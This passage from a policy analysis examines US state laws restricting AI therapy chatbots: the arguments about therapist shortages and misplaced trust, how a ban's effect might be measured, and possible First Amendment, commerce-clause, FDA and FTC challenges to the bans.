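A company often can't tell which users are vulnerable. Adults become suicidal too, teenagers lie about their age, and someone in the early stages of psychosis may seem merely enthusiastic. Supporters of bans could raise this difficulty in reply. It is a reason to apply a safety rule to every user, but it doesn't justify applying the rule only to products sold as therapy.

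The risk of misplaced trust is a stronger argument for bans. A company that calls its product a therapist benefits from trust that human therapists have earned. Joy Alafia, who heads the California Association of Marriage and Family Therapists, argues that people who seek therapy trust the human they are talking to, while a chatbot may miss emotional cues or simply validate whatever they say.

A representation ban stops that without taking the product away, and Utah's notices go further. But a person can know that a chatbot is software and still trust it too much. Adam Raine presumably knew this about ChatGPT. In the trial by Hlynsson and colleagues, telling people that their feedback came from an AI made no detectable difference to how they felt about working with its author. Disclosure probably helps people who are confused about what they are talking to more than those who know but have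 grown attached to it.

### The shortage of therapists

The most common objection to bans is that many people can't get a human therapist. The Reason Foundation raised a version of this objection to Nevada's law. Even Padilla's office, in the release announcing that SB 903 had passed, acknowledged that nearly a third of Californians live in areas with too few mental health providers.

New York state senator Kristen Gonzalez, who sponsored the companion law, gives an answer much like Kyle Hillman's in Illinois. She told Chatlani that the country is in a mental health crisis but shouldn't respond by replacing licensed professionals with "untrained AI chatbots" that can leak sensitive information.

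The effect of a ban on a person depends largely on what they would do without the chatbot. If they would otherwise see a therapist, current evidence suggests the chatbot is a poor substitute. If they would otherwise get no help, the trials suggest the chatbot has at least a small benefit for depression compared with nothing. A ban therefore seems to deprive these people of some benefit, though a smaller one than claims of a revolution in access imply.

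The rules for therapists may do more harm than the ban on companies. The Assembly committee describes a study of Wysa in which people were three times as likely to complete their therapy sessions if they used its AI tools between them. The study evaluated an existing service, so the people who used the tools may have been more motivated. Still, a therapist who could safely leave some practice exercises to a chatbot might have time for another client. Illinois forbids this if the chatbot communicates therapeutically with the client. The client can still discuss the same problem with ChatGPT without anyone clearly breaking the law, but that seems no safer, since no therapist is involved.

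### Switching to general-purpose chatbots

Slingshot complained that the Illinois ban shut out Ash and left unregulated chatbots available. If most users switch to those chatbots, a ban has less effect, good or bad. In the trial by Kuta and colleagues, ChatGPT reduced depression about as much as a purpose-built app did, so someone who switches may lose little. That weakens the objection that a ban reduces access to help, but the case for the ban is also weaker because the person gains little protection.

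The best defense of the ban here is that labels affect whether people keep looking for a therapist. Someone who believes they are already in therapy may stop looking, whereas someone who vents to ChatGPT may not. This is plausible and worth testing, but it supports a rule about labels more than a rule about products, and Tennessee has a less burdensome version of that rule.

Crisis rules also have a gap, since New York's covers only companion chatbots. California defines a companion chatbot partly by its ability to meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, with some exceptions. That definition might cover a general-purpose chatbot that remembers its users, though companies would surely contest this.

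### Incentives to build safer products

A third objection concerns the future, which Senator Angela Taylor also raised at the Nevada hearing. Illinois and Nevada ban the sale of an AI therapist with no human involved, however much it has been tested, so a company gains nothing in those states by paying for a good trial.

For now, this probably matters less than it sounds. Illinois has about 4% of the US population and Nevada about 1%, so a company that can sell its product everywhere else still has good reason to show that it works. California has more than a tenth of the population, so a ban there would have mattered much more. That may be one reason SB 903 included an exception for products with FDA clearance.

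The usefulness of such an exception depends on the FDA's process. According to the Assembly committee, trouble with that process helped close Woebot, whose scripted replies were much easier to check than generated ones. Utah's defense is far easier to obtain, but as Lopopolo describes it, a company qualifies by having a policy, without having to show that patients get better. A state could grant the defense only to companies that publish the results of a controlled trial and report serious failures. That would reward safer products more directly than either law does now.

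### Who gains from a ban

Critics also suspect therapists of protecting their income, a motive that supporters of the Illinois and California bills have partly acknowledged. One clause in SB 903 reflects the interest of the healthcare workers' union. It would have shielded therapists from discipline when their employer required them to use an AI tool and the violation came solely from something in the tool that they couldn't control. The protection is reasonable, and it is also the kind that unions negotiate for.

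Their opponents have money at stake too. Teladoc and TimelyCare sell remote care, and TechNet represents technology companies. Andrew Gounardes, a New York state senator who sponsored a law on AI transparency, complained to Chatlani that AI companies hire former legislative staff and lobbyists to gain influence in the states. Lighter rules can also serve an industry's interests. In 2025, two industry groups came to support SB 243 as an alternative to the stricter AB 1064, according to Tech Policy Press' *Newsom Sides With Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff*.

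Both sides have mixed motives, so looking at what each rule does is more useful. A rule meant purely to protect patients should exempt products that have proved safe and effective. Rhode Island's law does this now, and SB 903 would have done so, at least for products the FDA had cleared. The bans in Illinois and Nevada have no such exemption. Of the bans discussed here, those two are the hardest to explain by patient safety alone, though their sponsors may simply not have expected AI to improve so quickly.

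### How to tell whether a ban works

The Illinois and Nevada bans had been in force for about a year when the Assembly committee analyzed SB 903 in July 2026. The committee's analysis cites no results from either state, so California legislators seem to have voted without knowing what those bans had achieved.

A useful study would compare a state that has a ban with a similar one that doesn't, before and after the ban began. Researchers call this a difference-in-differences design. Suppose surveys in Illinois and Indiana produced these invented figures:

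| Share of adults | Illinois, before → after | Indiana, before → after | Estimated effect of the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use a therapy app | 5% → 2% | 5% → 4% | −2 points |
| Use a general-purpose chatbot for mental health | 15% → 19% | 15% → 17% | +2 points |

Use of therapy apps fell by three points in Illinois and by one point in Indiana, which had no ban, so the ban's estimated effect is a two-point drop. Use of general-purpose chatbots rose by the same two points, which would suggest that the ban mostly moved people from one product to the other. The estimate is valid only if use in the two states would otherwise have changed in the same way, which researchers could check by comparing trends from earlier years.

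Existing national surveys are too small to measure changes within a single state. KFF polled 1,343 adults, of whom perhaps 50 would live in Illinois. In a sample that small, a figure of 16% could easily be off by ten points either way. A study would need thousands of people in each state to detect a two-point change.

Suicide deaths are even harder to use as a measure. In a state with 1,500 suicides a year, chance typically moves the number by about 39, the square root of 1,500. A one-year change of less than about 80 deaths, or 5%, would be hard to distinguish from chance. Therapy apps have too few users for a ban to produce a change that large in either direction. Visits to therapists, calls to crisis lines and emergency treatment for self-harm are more common, so researchers would be more likely to detect an effect on them.

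Slingshot may have the most direct evidence, since it should know roughly how many people in Illinois used Ash before it blocked them. A survey of those people could show whether they then found a therapist, switched to ChatGPT or gave up looking for help. An independent researcher would have to run it, because Slingshot has already given its former users its own view of the law.

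## Can courts or the federal government overturn the bans?

Courts could overturn the bans, but as of early December 2026, no lawsuit against any of the seven laws on Ruder's list is publicly known, so any prediction has to rely on cases about other laws. The First Amendment is the greatest threat to the bans, because the Supreme Court ruled in March 2026 that a therapist's conversation with a client is speech. Congress could also override the bans but has not done so, and the president cannot do it alone.

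### Who could bring a case

A company could sue before being fined. Kaley Chiles, the counselor who won the March 2026 case, sued Colorado before it had disciplined her, and the Court let her proceed because she faced a credible threat of enforcement. Slingshot AI, which blocked Illinois users from its app Ash, could probably show that it faces one too, since IDFPR has promised to fine every confirmed violation.

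A lawsuit would be expensive, though, and to show that the ban applies to Ash, Slingshot would have to say that Ash provides therapy or something close to it. That admission could interest the FDA, which regulates software that treats a disease.

A user who lost access to an app might also sue, and so might a licensed therapist who wants to give clients a chatbot to use between sessions. The therapist may have the strongest case of any plaintiff because of the Chiles decision.

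### Is talk therapy speech or conduct?

States have long treated therapy, like surgery, as professional conduct, which they can regulate for any sensible reason. If therapy is speech, they have to justify their rules much more fully.

The modern law starts with *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (2018), usually called *NIFLA*. California had required crisis pregnancy clinics to make certain statements to their clients and argued that "professional speech" deserves less protection than other speech. The Supreme Court rejected that argument, but it recognized two situations in which states have more freedom to regulate what professionals say. States can require professionals to disclose plain, uncontroversial facts in commercial speech, and they can regulate conduct in ways that affect speech only incidentally. For example, a surgeon must explain an operation's risks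 because cutting into a patient without consent would be an assault.

*NIFLA* did not settle what happens when treatment consists entirely of talking. Federal appeals courts disagreed on this question, which reached the Supreme Court in a challenge to a Colorado law that barred licensed counselors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity.

The U.S. Supreme Court ruled 8–1 for Chiles in *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026). Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that "all Ms. Chiles does is speak with clients," since she prescribes no drugs and uses no physical techniques. He reasoned that calling her speech a treatment did not turn it into conduct. He compared the case to *Cohen v. California*, in which the state had charged a man with disturbing the peace for wearing a jacket with an obscene slogan. People usually break such laws by brawling or shouting, but Cohen was charged only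 because of his message.

Colorado's law also favored one opinion over another, which is called viewpoint discrimination. It let counselors support a client's gay or transgender identity but barred them from helping the client try to change it, even if the client asked. The Court treats viewpoint discrimination as an especially serious violation of free speech. It sent the case back for the lower courts to apply strict scrutiny, under which the state must show that its law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. SCOTUSblog reported that the justices strongly hinted that the law would fail.

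Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, the only dissenter, argued that therapy is medical care even when a therapist delivers it in words. Patients can't easily judge a treatment, so states set standards of care, which always means choosing some views over others. For instance, a state can stop a dietician from telling an anorexic patient to eat less. Gorsuch answered that professional consensus can be wrong. The American Psychiatric Association once classed homosexuality as a mental disorder, and under Colorado's argument, a state could then have forbidden counselors to affirm gay clients.

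Chiles clearly affects other conversion therapy bans, which exist in 23 states according to Bloomberg Government's *Conversion Therapy Ruling Raises Challenges for State Regulation* (2026). Its effect on licensing is less clear. The legal scholar Erwin Chemerinsky warned in SCOTUSblog that the ruling could endanger countless rules about what professionals say, and he called the Court's decisions on the subject inconsistent.

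### How Chiles differs from a ban on AI therapists

Unlike Colorado's law, the AI therapy bans do not favor one viewpoint over another. Illinois, for example, forbids an AI therapist whether it encourages clients to leave their spouses or to stay with them. Its law is probably still content-based, because it applies only to conversations meant to treat or improve mental health.

Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, wrote separately that a law of this kind would pose "a different and more difficult question." She suggested that rules about speech in doctors' and counselors' offices might not need strict scrutiny if they carry no real risk of censorship. Jackson would presumably uphold such rules even more readily. Three justices might therefore be open to a viewpoint-neutral ban, two short of a majority. The other six did not address the question directly but repeated the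 general rule that content-based laws get strict scrutiny.

Gorsuch's discussion of licensing also gives the states an argument. He wrote that licensing laws have traditionally dealt with the qualifications for entering a profession, and that this does not give the state a right to dictate the professional's opinions. A practice ban is mainly about qualifications. But Gorsuch also noted that the first state bill to license counselors apparently dates from 1976, too recent to establish the long tradition that would exempt such laws from ordinary First Amendment rules.

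Illinois could not avoid this problem by arguing that it punishes unlicensed practice and restricts speech only incidentally. Under Chiles, a state can restrict speech this way when the speech is closely tied to a separate unlawful act, such as selling contraband. The argument fails if the only unlawful act is the conversation itself.

### The first licensing law to fail under Chiles

Less than three months after *Chiles*, a federal judge applied it to a licensing law in *Brokamp v. District of Columbia* (2026). Elizabeth Brokamp is a counselor licensed in Virginia who treats clients by video and telephone. She sued in 2020 because Washington, D.C., required her to get a second license to see clients there, and she won in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia on June 24, 2026.

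The judge did not decide whether strict scrutiny applied, because the law failed an easier test. Under intermediate scrutiny, a government must show that its rule advances an important interest and does not restrict much more speech than necessary. The District had two problems:

- It had no evidence that unlicensed counselors were harming anyone there. When it adopted the requirement, its own officials had testified that they knew of no public need for it.
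- It could have protected clients just as well by accepting Virginia licenses. It had already let some out-of-state counselors treat existing clients by video during the pandemic, and it had no evidence that this hurt anyone.

*Federal Court Applies Chiles v. Salazar to Teletherapy Licensing Challenge*, from the social workers' association NASW, stresses that the decision is narrow. It protects only Brokamp, and D.C. still licenses counselors. NASW also worries that courts will treat therapy as mere conversation and neglect the training and duties that go with it. Psychotherapy Notes, a commentary site, writes that the law firm behind one of the two cases hopes to make it much harder for states to regulate psychotherapy.

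That firm, the Institute for Justice, has been winning similar cases. In June 2026, according to its *occupational speech* press releases, it won a final victory for a "death doula" in Fort Wayne, Indiana, who had challenged state restrictions on discussing end-of-life care. But the firm lost an earlier case, Brokamp's challenge to New York's licensing law. The federal appeals court there upheld the law in 2023, partly because New York's legislators had collected evidence of harm by untrained and unethical practitioners. The Supreme Court declined to hear her appeal. The appeals court ruled before Chiles, so its reasoning may no longer hold.

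An AI company could make only half of Brokamp's argument. She was already qualified, and D.C. could have recognized her existing license. No state licenses AI therapists, so Illinois would have no license to recognize. But Illinois, like D.C., would have to produce evidence.

### Is a chatbot's reply protected speech?

In Chiles, the court assumed throughout that the speaker was human. A chatbot has no constitutional rights, so a company challenging a ban would have to argue that the ban violates its own rights or its users' rights.

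TechFreedom, a technology policy group, makes both claims in *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026). It argues that developers make editorial decisions, much as a newspaper does, when they choose what a model should and should not say. It also argues that people have a right to receive information, whoever or whatever produces it. Under the second argument, it would not matter that nobody at Slingshot chose the exact words Ash uses with a particular user.

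The best counterargument is that a chatbot's replies don't express anyone's views. A newspaper editor reads an article before printing it, but a chatbot's developer sees a reply only after the user does, if at all. The developer of a therapy app therefore often can't say what view a given reply was meant to convey.

The only well-known ruling on whether AI output is protected speech comes from *Garcia*, the lawsuit over Sewell Setzer's death, and it left the question open. The judge declined to hold that the output was protected at that stage of the case, according to the text of Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot*, though its headline goes further. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* calls the decision a "punt." The law firm Mintz (2025) overstated the decision when it reported that the judge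 had ruled for the first time that an AI model's output is not protected speech. The judge also agreed that Character.AI could assert its users' right to receive the chatbot's speech, which a therapy app could cite in its favor. The case settled before an appeals court could clarify the ruling.

An August 2026 decision could help the states. A California judge refused to block a law against addictive social media feeds for minors. *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the judge's reasoning that a personalized feed is a "mirror" of the user's own interests and not free speech. A state could make a similar argument about a chatbot that tells users what they want to hear. The comparison is imperfect because a feed arranges posts that other people wrote, while a chatbot writes new sentences that a user reads as advice.

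Other AI companies are already testing these arguments. xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, sued Colorado in April 2026 over a law on discrimination by AI systems, claiming that the law interfered with "speech-based editorial decisions." *How Litigants Are Testing Conversion Therapy Ruling's Scope* (Graves, Weinstein and Hedlin, 2026) reports that the court put the case on hold and that Colorado then repealed the provisions at issue. RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, has told a New York court that Chiles protects its recommendations as advice. The state answers that the law targets price-fixing, which is illegal whether or not it involves speech. That case was still pending in July.

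xAI has also sued over Minnesota's ban on "nudification" tools, which create fake nude images of real people. Masnick and Gellis, in *strict scrutiny*, a collection of posts on the blog Techdirt, support the tool's critics but consider the law far too broad. This case may be the closest to a challenge to an AI therapy ban, since it also concerns a state that forbade a kind of AI product outright. A ruling on whether xAI's images are speech would be useful to both sides in a therapy case, though images of real people raise issues of privacy that a conversation about anxiety does not.

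### How a challenge to Illinois's ban might go

If Slingshot sued and a court agreed that Ash's replies were speech, then even under intermediate scrutiny Illinois would have to prove that AI therapists cause real harm and that its ban reduces that harm.

Illinois would have more evidence than D.C. did. It could cite the Stanford-led test, in which models gave inappropriate replies more often than human therapists did, and the Therabot team's warning against leaving such chatbots unsupervised. But the company's lawyers would point out that the models in the Stanford test are old, that Therabot's users improved, and that the deaths cited by the ban's supporters involved companion and general-purpose chatbots, which the law mostly doesn't cover. This last point could considerably weaken the state's case if a judge asked whether the ban fits the problem.

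The company would also list less restrictive options, such as Utah's disclosures, New York's crisis protocol and Rhode Island's exemption for FDA-cleared tools. If those rules protect people about as well, Illinois's ban restricts more speech than necessary. The state could answer that nobody knows whether they protect people as well, but it would have the burden of proof. Illinois has also said that it wants to protect therapists' jobs, but a court is unlikely to accept that as a reason to restrict what people can read or hear.

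The outcome depends mostly on two questions that the Supreme Court has not answered: whether a chatbot's output is speech and, if so, whether strict scrutiny applies to the ban. Illinois would probably lose under strict scrutiny but would almost certainly win if the court held that the output is not speech.

The limits on therapists may be more vulnerable than the ban on companies. Illinois bars licensed psychologists from letting an AI communicate therapeutically with clients, even if the clients consent. These psychologists have already met the state's qualifications, so the restriction looks more like the one in Chiles, where the state told a qualified professional how to conduct therapy. Illinois could reply that it is restricting a tool rather than an opinion, as it might restrict an unsafe medical device. This argument is respectable, and it would be stronger if the rule exempted tools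 that work.

### Why representation bans are safer

The First Amendment does not protect fraud, and it gives little protection to false or misleading advertising. A company that calls its chatbot a licensed psychologist is making a false statement, so Tennessee's ban on such claims would probably survive a First Amendment challenge. The same is true of the part of Nevada's law that forbids companies from calling their AI a therapist.

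Courts may treat true statements differently from false ones. In 2024, Louisiana's psychology board threatened two licensed therapists, a counselor and a social worker, with criminal referral for naming their practice the "Psychological Wellness Institute." Neither had claimed to be a psychologist. In 2026, a federal judge temporarily stopped the board from enforcing the law restricting the word "psychological," according to the Center for Individual Rights' *Federal Court Halts Enforcement of Louisiana’s Ban on People Saying “Psychological”*. The center says the judge rejected the state's claim that the word was inherently misleading when the therapists used it, but its account is one-sided because it represented them.

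Some representation bans could have the same problem. Colorado forbids any wording that implies an AI's output is equivalent to a licensed therapist's services. Such wording is misleading today, given the evidence. If a large trial someday showed that an AI treated a particular condition as well as licensed therapists do, a company might want to advertise the finding, and a ban on doing so would be hard to defend. Tennessee's phrase "able to act as" a qualified professional has a similar weakness.

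No court has ruled on any of these laws, so the ratings below are rough judgments:

| Type of rule | Example | Risk from a free-speech challenge | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice ban on companies | Illinois, Nevada | High if a chatbot's output is speech | It forbids the whole conversation |
| Limit on therapists' use of AI | Illinois | Moderate to high | The therapist is already qualified |
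| Ban on false credentials | Tennessee | Low | False advertising gets little protection |
| Ban on implying equivalence | Colorado | Low now, higher if AI improves | The claim could become true |
| Disclosure law | Utah | Low | It requires plain facts |
| Crisis protocol | New York | Low to moderate | It requires the company to respond in a certain way |

The civil liberties group FIRE would rate the last two rules as riskier. It compares New York's reminders and crisis protocols to state social media laws, several of which courts have blocked. But *NIFLA* expressly allows states to require factual disclosures in commercial speech, and "this is an AI" is factual and uncontroversial.

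### Can one state regulate a national service?

The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and courts have long read this as limiting the states even when Congress has not acted. A state may not favor its own businesses over out-of-state ones. A law that treats both equally can still fail if its burden on interstate commerce clearly outweighs its local benefits, though courts rarely strike down a law on that ground.

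The therapy bans are an example of the patchwork of state laws that AI companies often complain about. An app for anxiety can be legal in Tennessee but probably illegal in Maine. But inconvenience alone does not make a law unconstitutional. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California law against selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although nearly all the pork Californians ate came from other states. The Court rejected the idea that a state law is automatically invalid because it affects how businesses operate elsewhere.

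The therapy bans are easier to defend than the pork law. A farmer can't easily tell which pig will end up in California, but Slingshot could block users in Illinois and keep selling Ash in Indiana unchanged. A ban would be more vulnerable if a state tried to punish a company for serving people in other states, but none of the laws clearly does this. A company might also argue that requiring an Illinois license discriminates against professionals from other states, but every state licenses professionals this way.

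### Has the federal government overridden the bans?

The federal government has not overturned the bans. Federal law overrides conflicting state law (preemption), but this normally requires an act of Congress or a valid regulation made under one.

Congress came close to blocking state AI laws in 2025, when the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of a large budget bill. Several Republican senators called it a "giveaway to Big Tech," Mintz reported, and others doubted that it belonged in a budget bill. The Senate removed it by a vote of 99 to 1 on July 1. Digital Health Insights' *New Illinois law prevents AI from becoming your new therapist* (2025) presented Illinois as taking advantage of that defeat with its ban, signed a month later.

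President Trump then tried to discourage state AI laws without Congress. In an executive order on December 11, 2025, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over these laws. He told the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered burdensome and to withhold some federal broadband money from the states that had them. He also asked his advisers to draft a bill for Congress that would preempt state laws.

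An executive order directs federal agencies and cannot repeal a state statute. The task force would have to win in court on a legal ground such as interstate commerce or an existing federal rule. The Justice Department is not known to have sued over an AI therapy ban. The broadband money gives the administration some influence over legislators, but a state that gave in would still have to repeal its own law.

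The order says that the proposed bill should not preempt state laws on child safety. This exception applies only to the bill, so the task force could still challenge a child safety law. The exception would not clearly protect the therapy bans, because they apply to users of every age, apart from Nevada's rules for schools. The order has no exception for professional licensing, though one would fit the bans much better.

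In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress use that bill to preempt state AI laws that impose undue burdens, but leave states their general powers to protect children and prevent fraud. It also said that states should not burden people's use of AI for activities that would be lawful without it. Providing therapy without a license is generally unlawful with or without AI, so Illinois could argue that its ban meets this standard. Congress had not passed such a law by early December 2026.

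If Congress ever preempted state laws aimed at AI, the wording of the bans could matter a great deal. Illinois's main prohibition covers everyone who offers therapy without a licensed professional, and mentions AI as one example. Illinois could concede that the mention of AI was preempted and argue that the rest of the sentence still applied to Ash. Nevada's prohibitions single out AI companies, so a preemption law could invalidate them entirely. In a free-speech case, however, Illinois's broader wording could hurt the state, because a ban that also covers conversations between humans restricts more speech.

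### Would FDA clearance override a state ban?

Under federal law, software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease. Intended use depends largely on what the maker claims. An app sold as a treatment for depression is a device, while an app that encourages relaxation is usually a general wellness product, which the FDA leaves alone. The rewording that helps a company avoid Illinois's ban can therefore also let it avoid FDA regulation.

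The FDA has cleared some apps that treat mental illness. In 2024 it cleared Rejoyn, a prescription app that adults with depression use alongside medication. Rejoyn takes patients through set exercises and lessons and does not compose its own replies. When the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee met on November 6, 2025, to discuss mental health devices built on generative AI, the agency had not authorized any. It is not clear that this has changed.

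The committee considered a hypothetical chatbot that a doctor prescribes to an adult with depression. Its members saw a possible benefit for people who can't get care, but they worried that a chatbot would miss signs of suicidal thinking, make things up or change its behavior after an update. They wanted good trials, human involvement when a patient is in danger, and monitoring after a product goes on sale. They were more cautious about products sold without a prescription and about use by children. The FDA does not have to follow the committee's advice.

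The federal device statute bars states from adding safety or effectiveness requirements that differ from federal ones. A conflict with the state bans would arise mainly in Illinois and Nevada, because Maine and Rhode Island have exceptions for products with federal authorization. How much the statute helps a company depends on how its product reached the market.

Most devices go through clearance, in which the maker shows that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court held that this process generally did not block state-law claims, because the FDA had compared products without setting specific safety requirements. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Court held that the much stricter process of premarket approval did block them. New kinds of low- or moderate-risk products, which might include AI therapists, often take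 a third route called De Novo review. The FDA can set specific requirements for these products, but courts have said less about how far those requirements displace state law.

A state would also argue that it is regulating the practice of therapy, which federal law leaves to the states, rather than the device. Courts have been divided on similar questions about drugs. In 2014 a federal judge stopped Massachusetts from banning Zohydro, an FDA-approved opioid painkiller, but in 2025 a federal appeals court let West Virginia restrict an FDA-approved abortion drug. Ordinary clearance would probably not override the Illinois or Nevada ban. Full premarket approval would give a company a serious argument, but few companies would pay for that process just to test it.

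FDA clearance might help more in a free-speech case. Illinois would have a hard time claiming that a ban with no exceptions was properly tailored if a federal agency had found a particular AI therapist safe and effective.

### What the Federal Trade Commission can do

The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, but it does not license therapists or approve products. For its September 2025 inquiry, it ordered seven companies (Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI) to explain how their companion chatbots affect children. None of the seven mainly makes therapy apps. The FTC asked how they test for harm, how they make money from users' attention, and what they do with the conversations. It issued the orders under its power to study an industry and did not accuse any of the companies of breaking the law.

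The inquiry does not limit what states can do. State consumer protection laws have coexisted with the FTC's for decades, and a federal case against a company would not stop Illinois from fining it for the same product.

The FTC has already acted against a company that claimed its AI could do a professional's work. DoNotPay advertised "the world's first robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human lawyer. Under a settlement finalized in early 2025, the company paid $193,000 and had to stop making such claims without evidence. A similar case against a company offering an AI therapist would have the effect of a representation ban in all 50 states, though a company with good evidence could keep making its claims.
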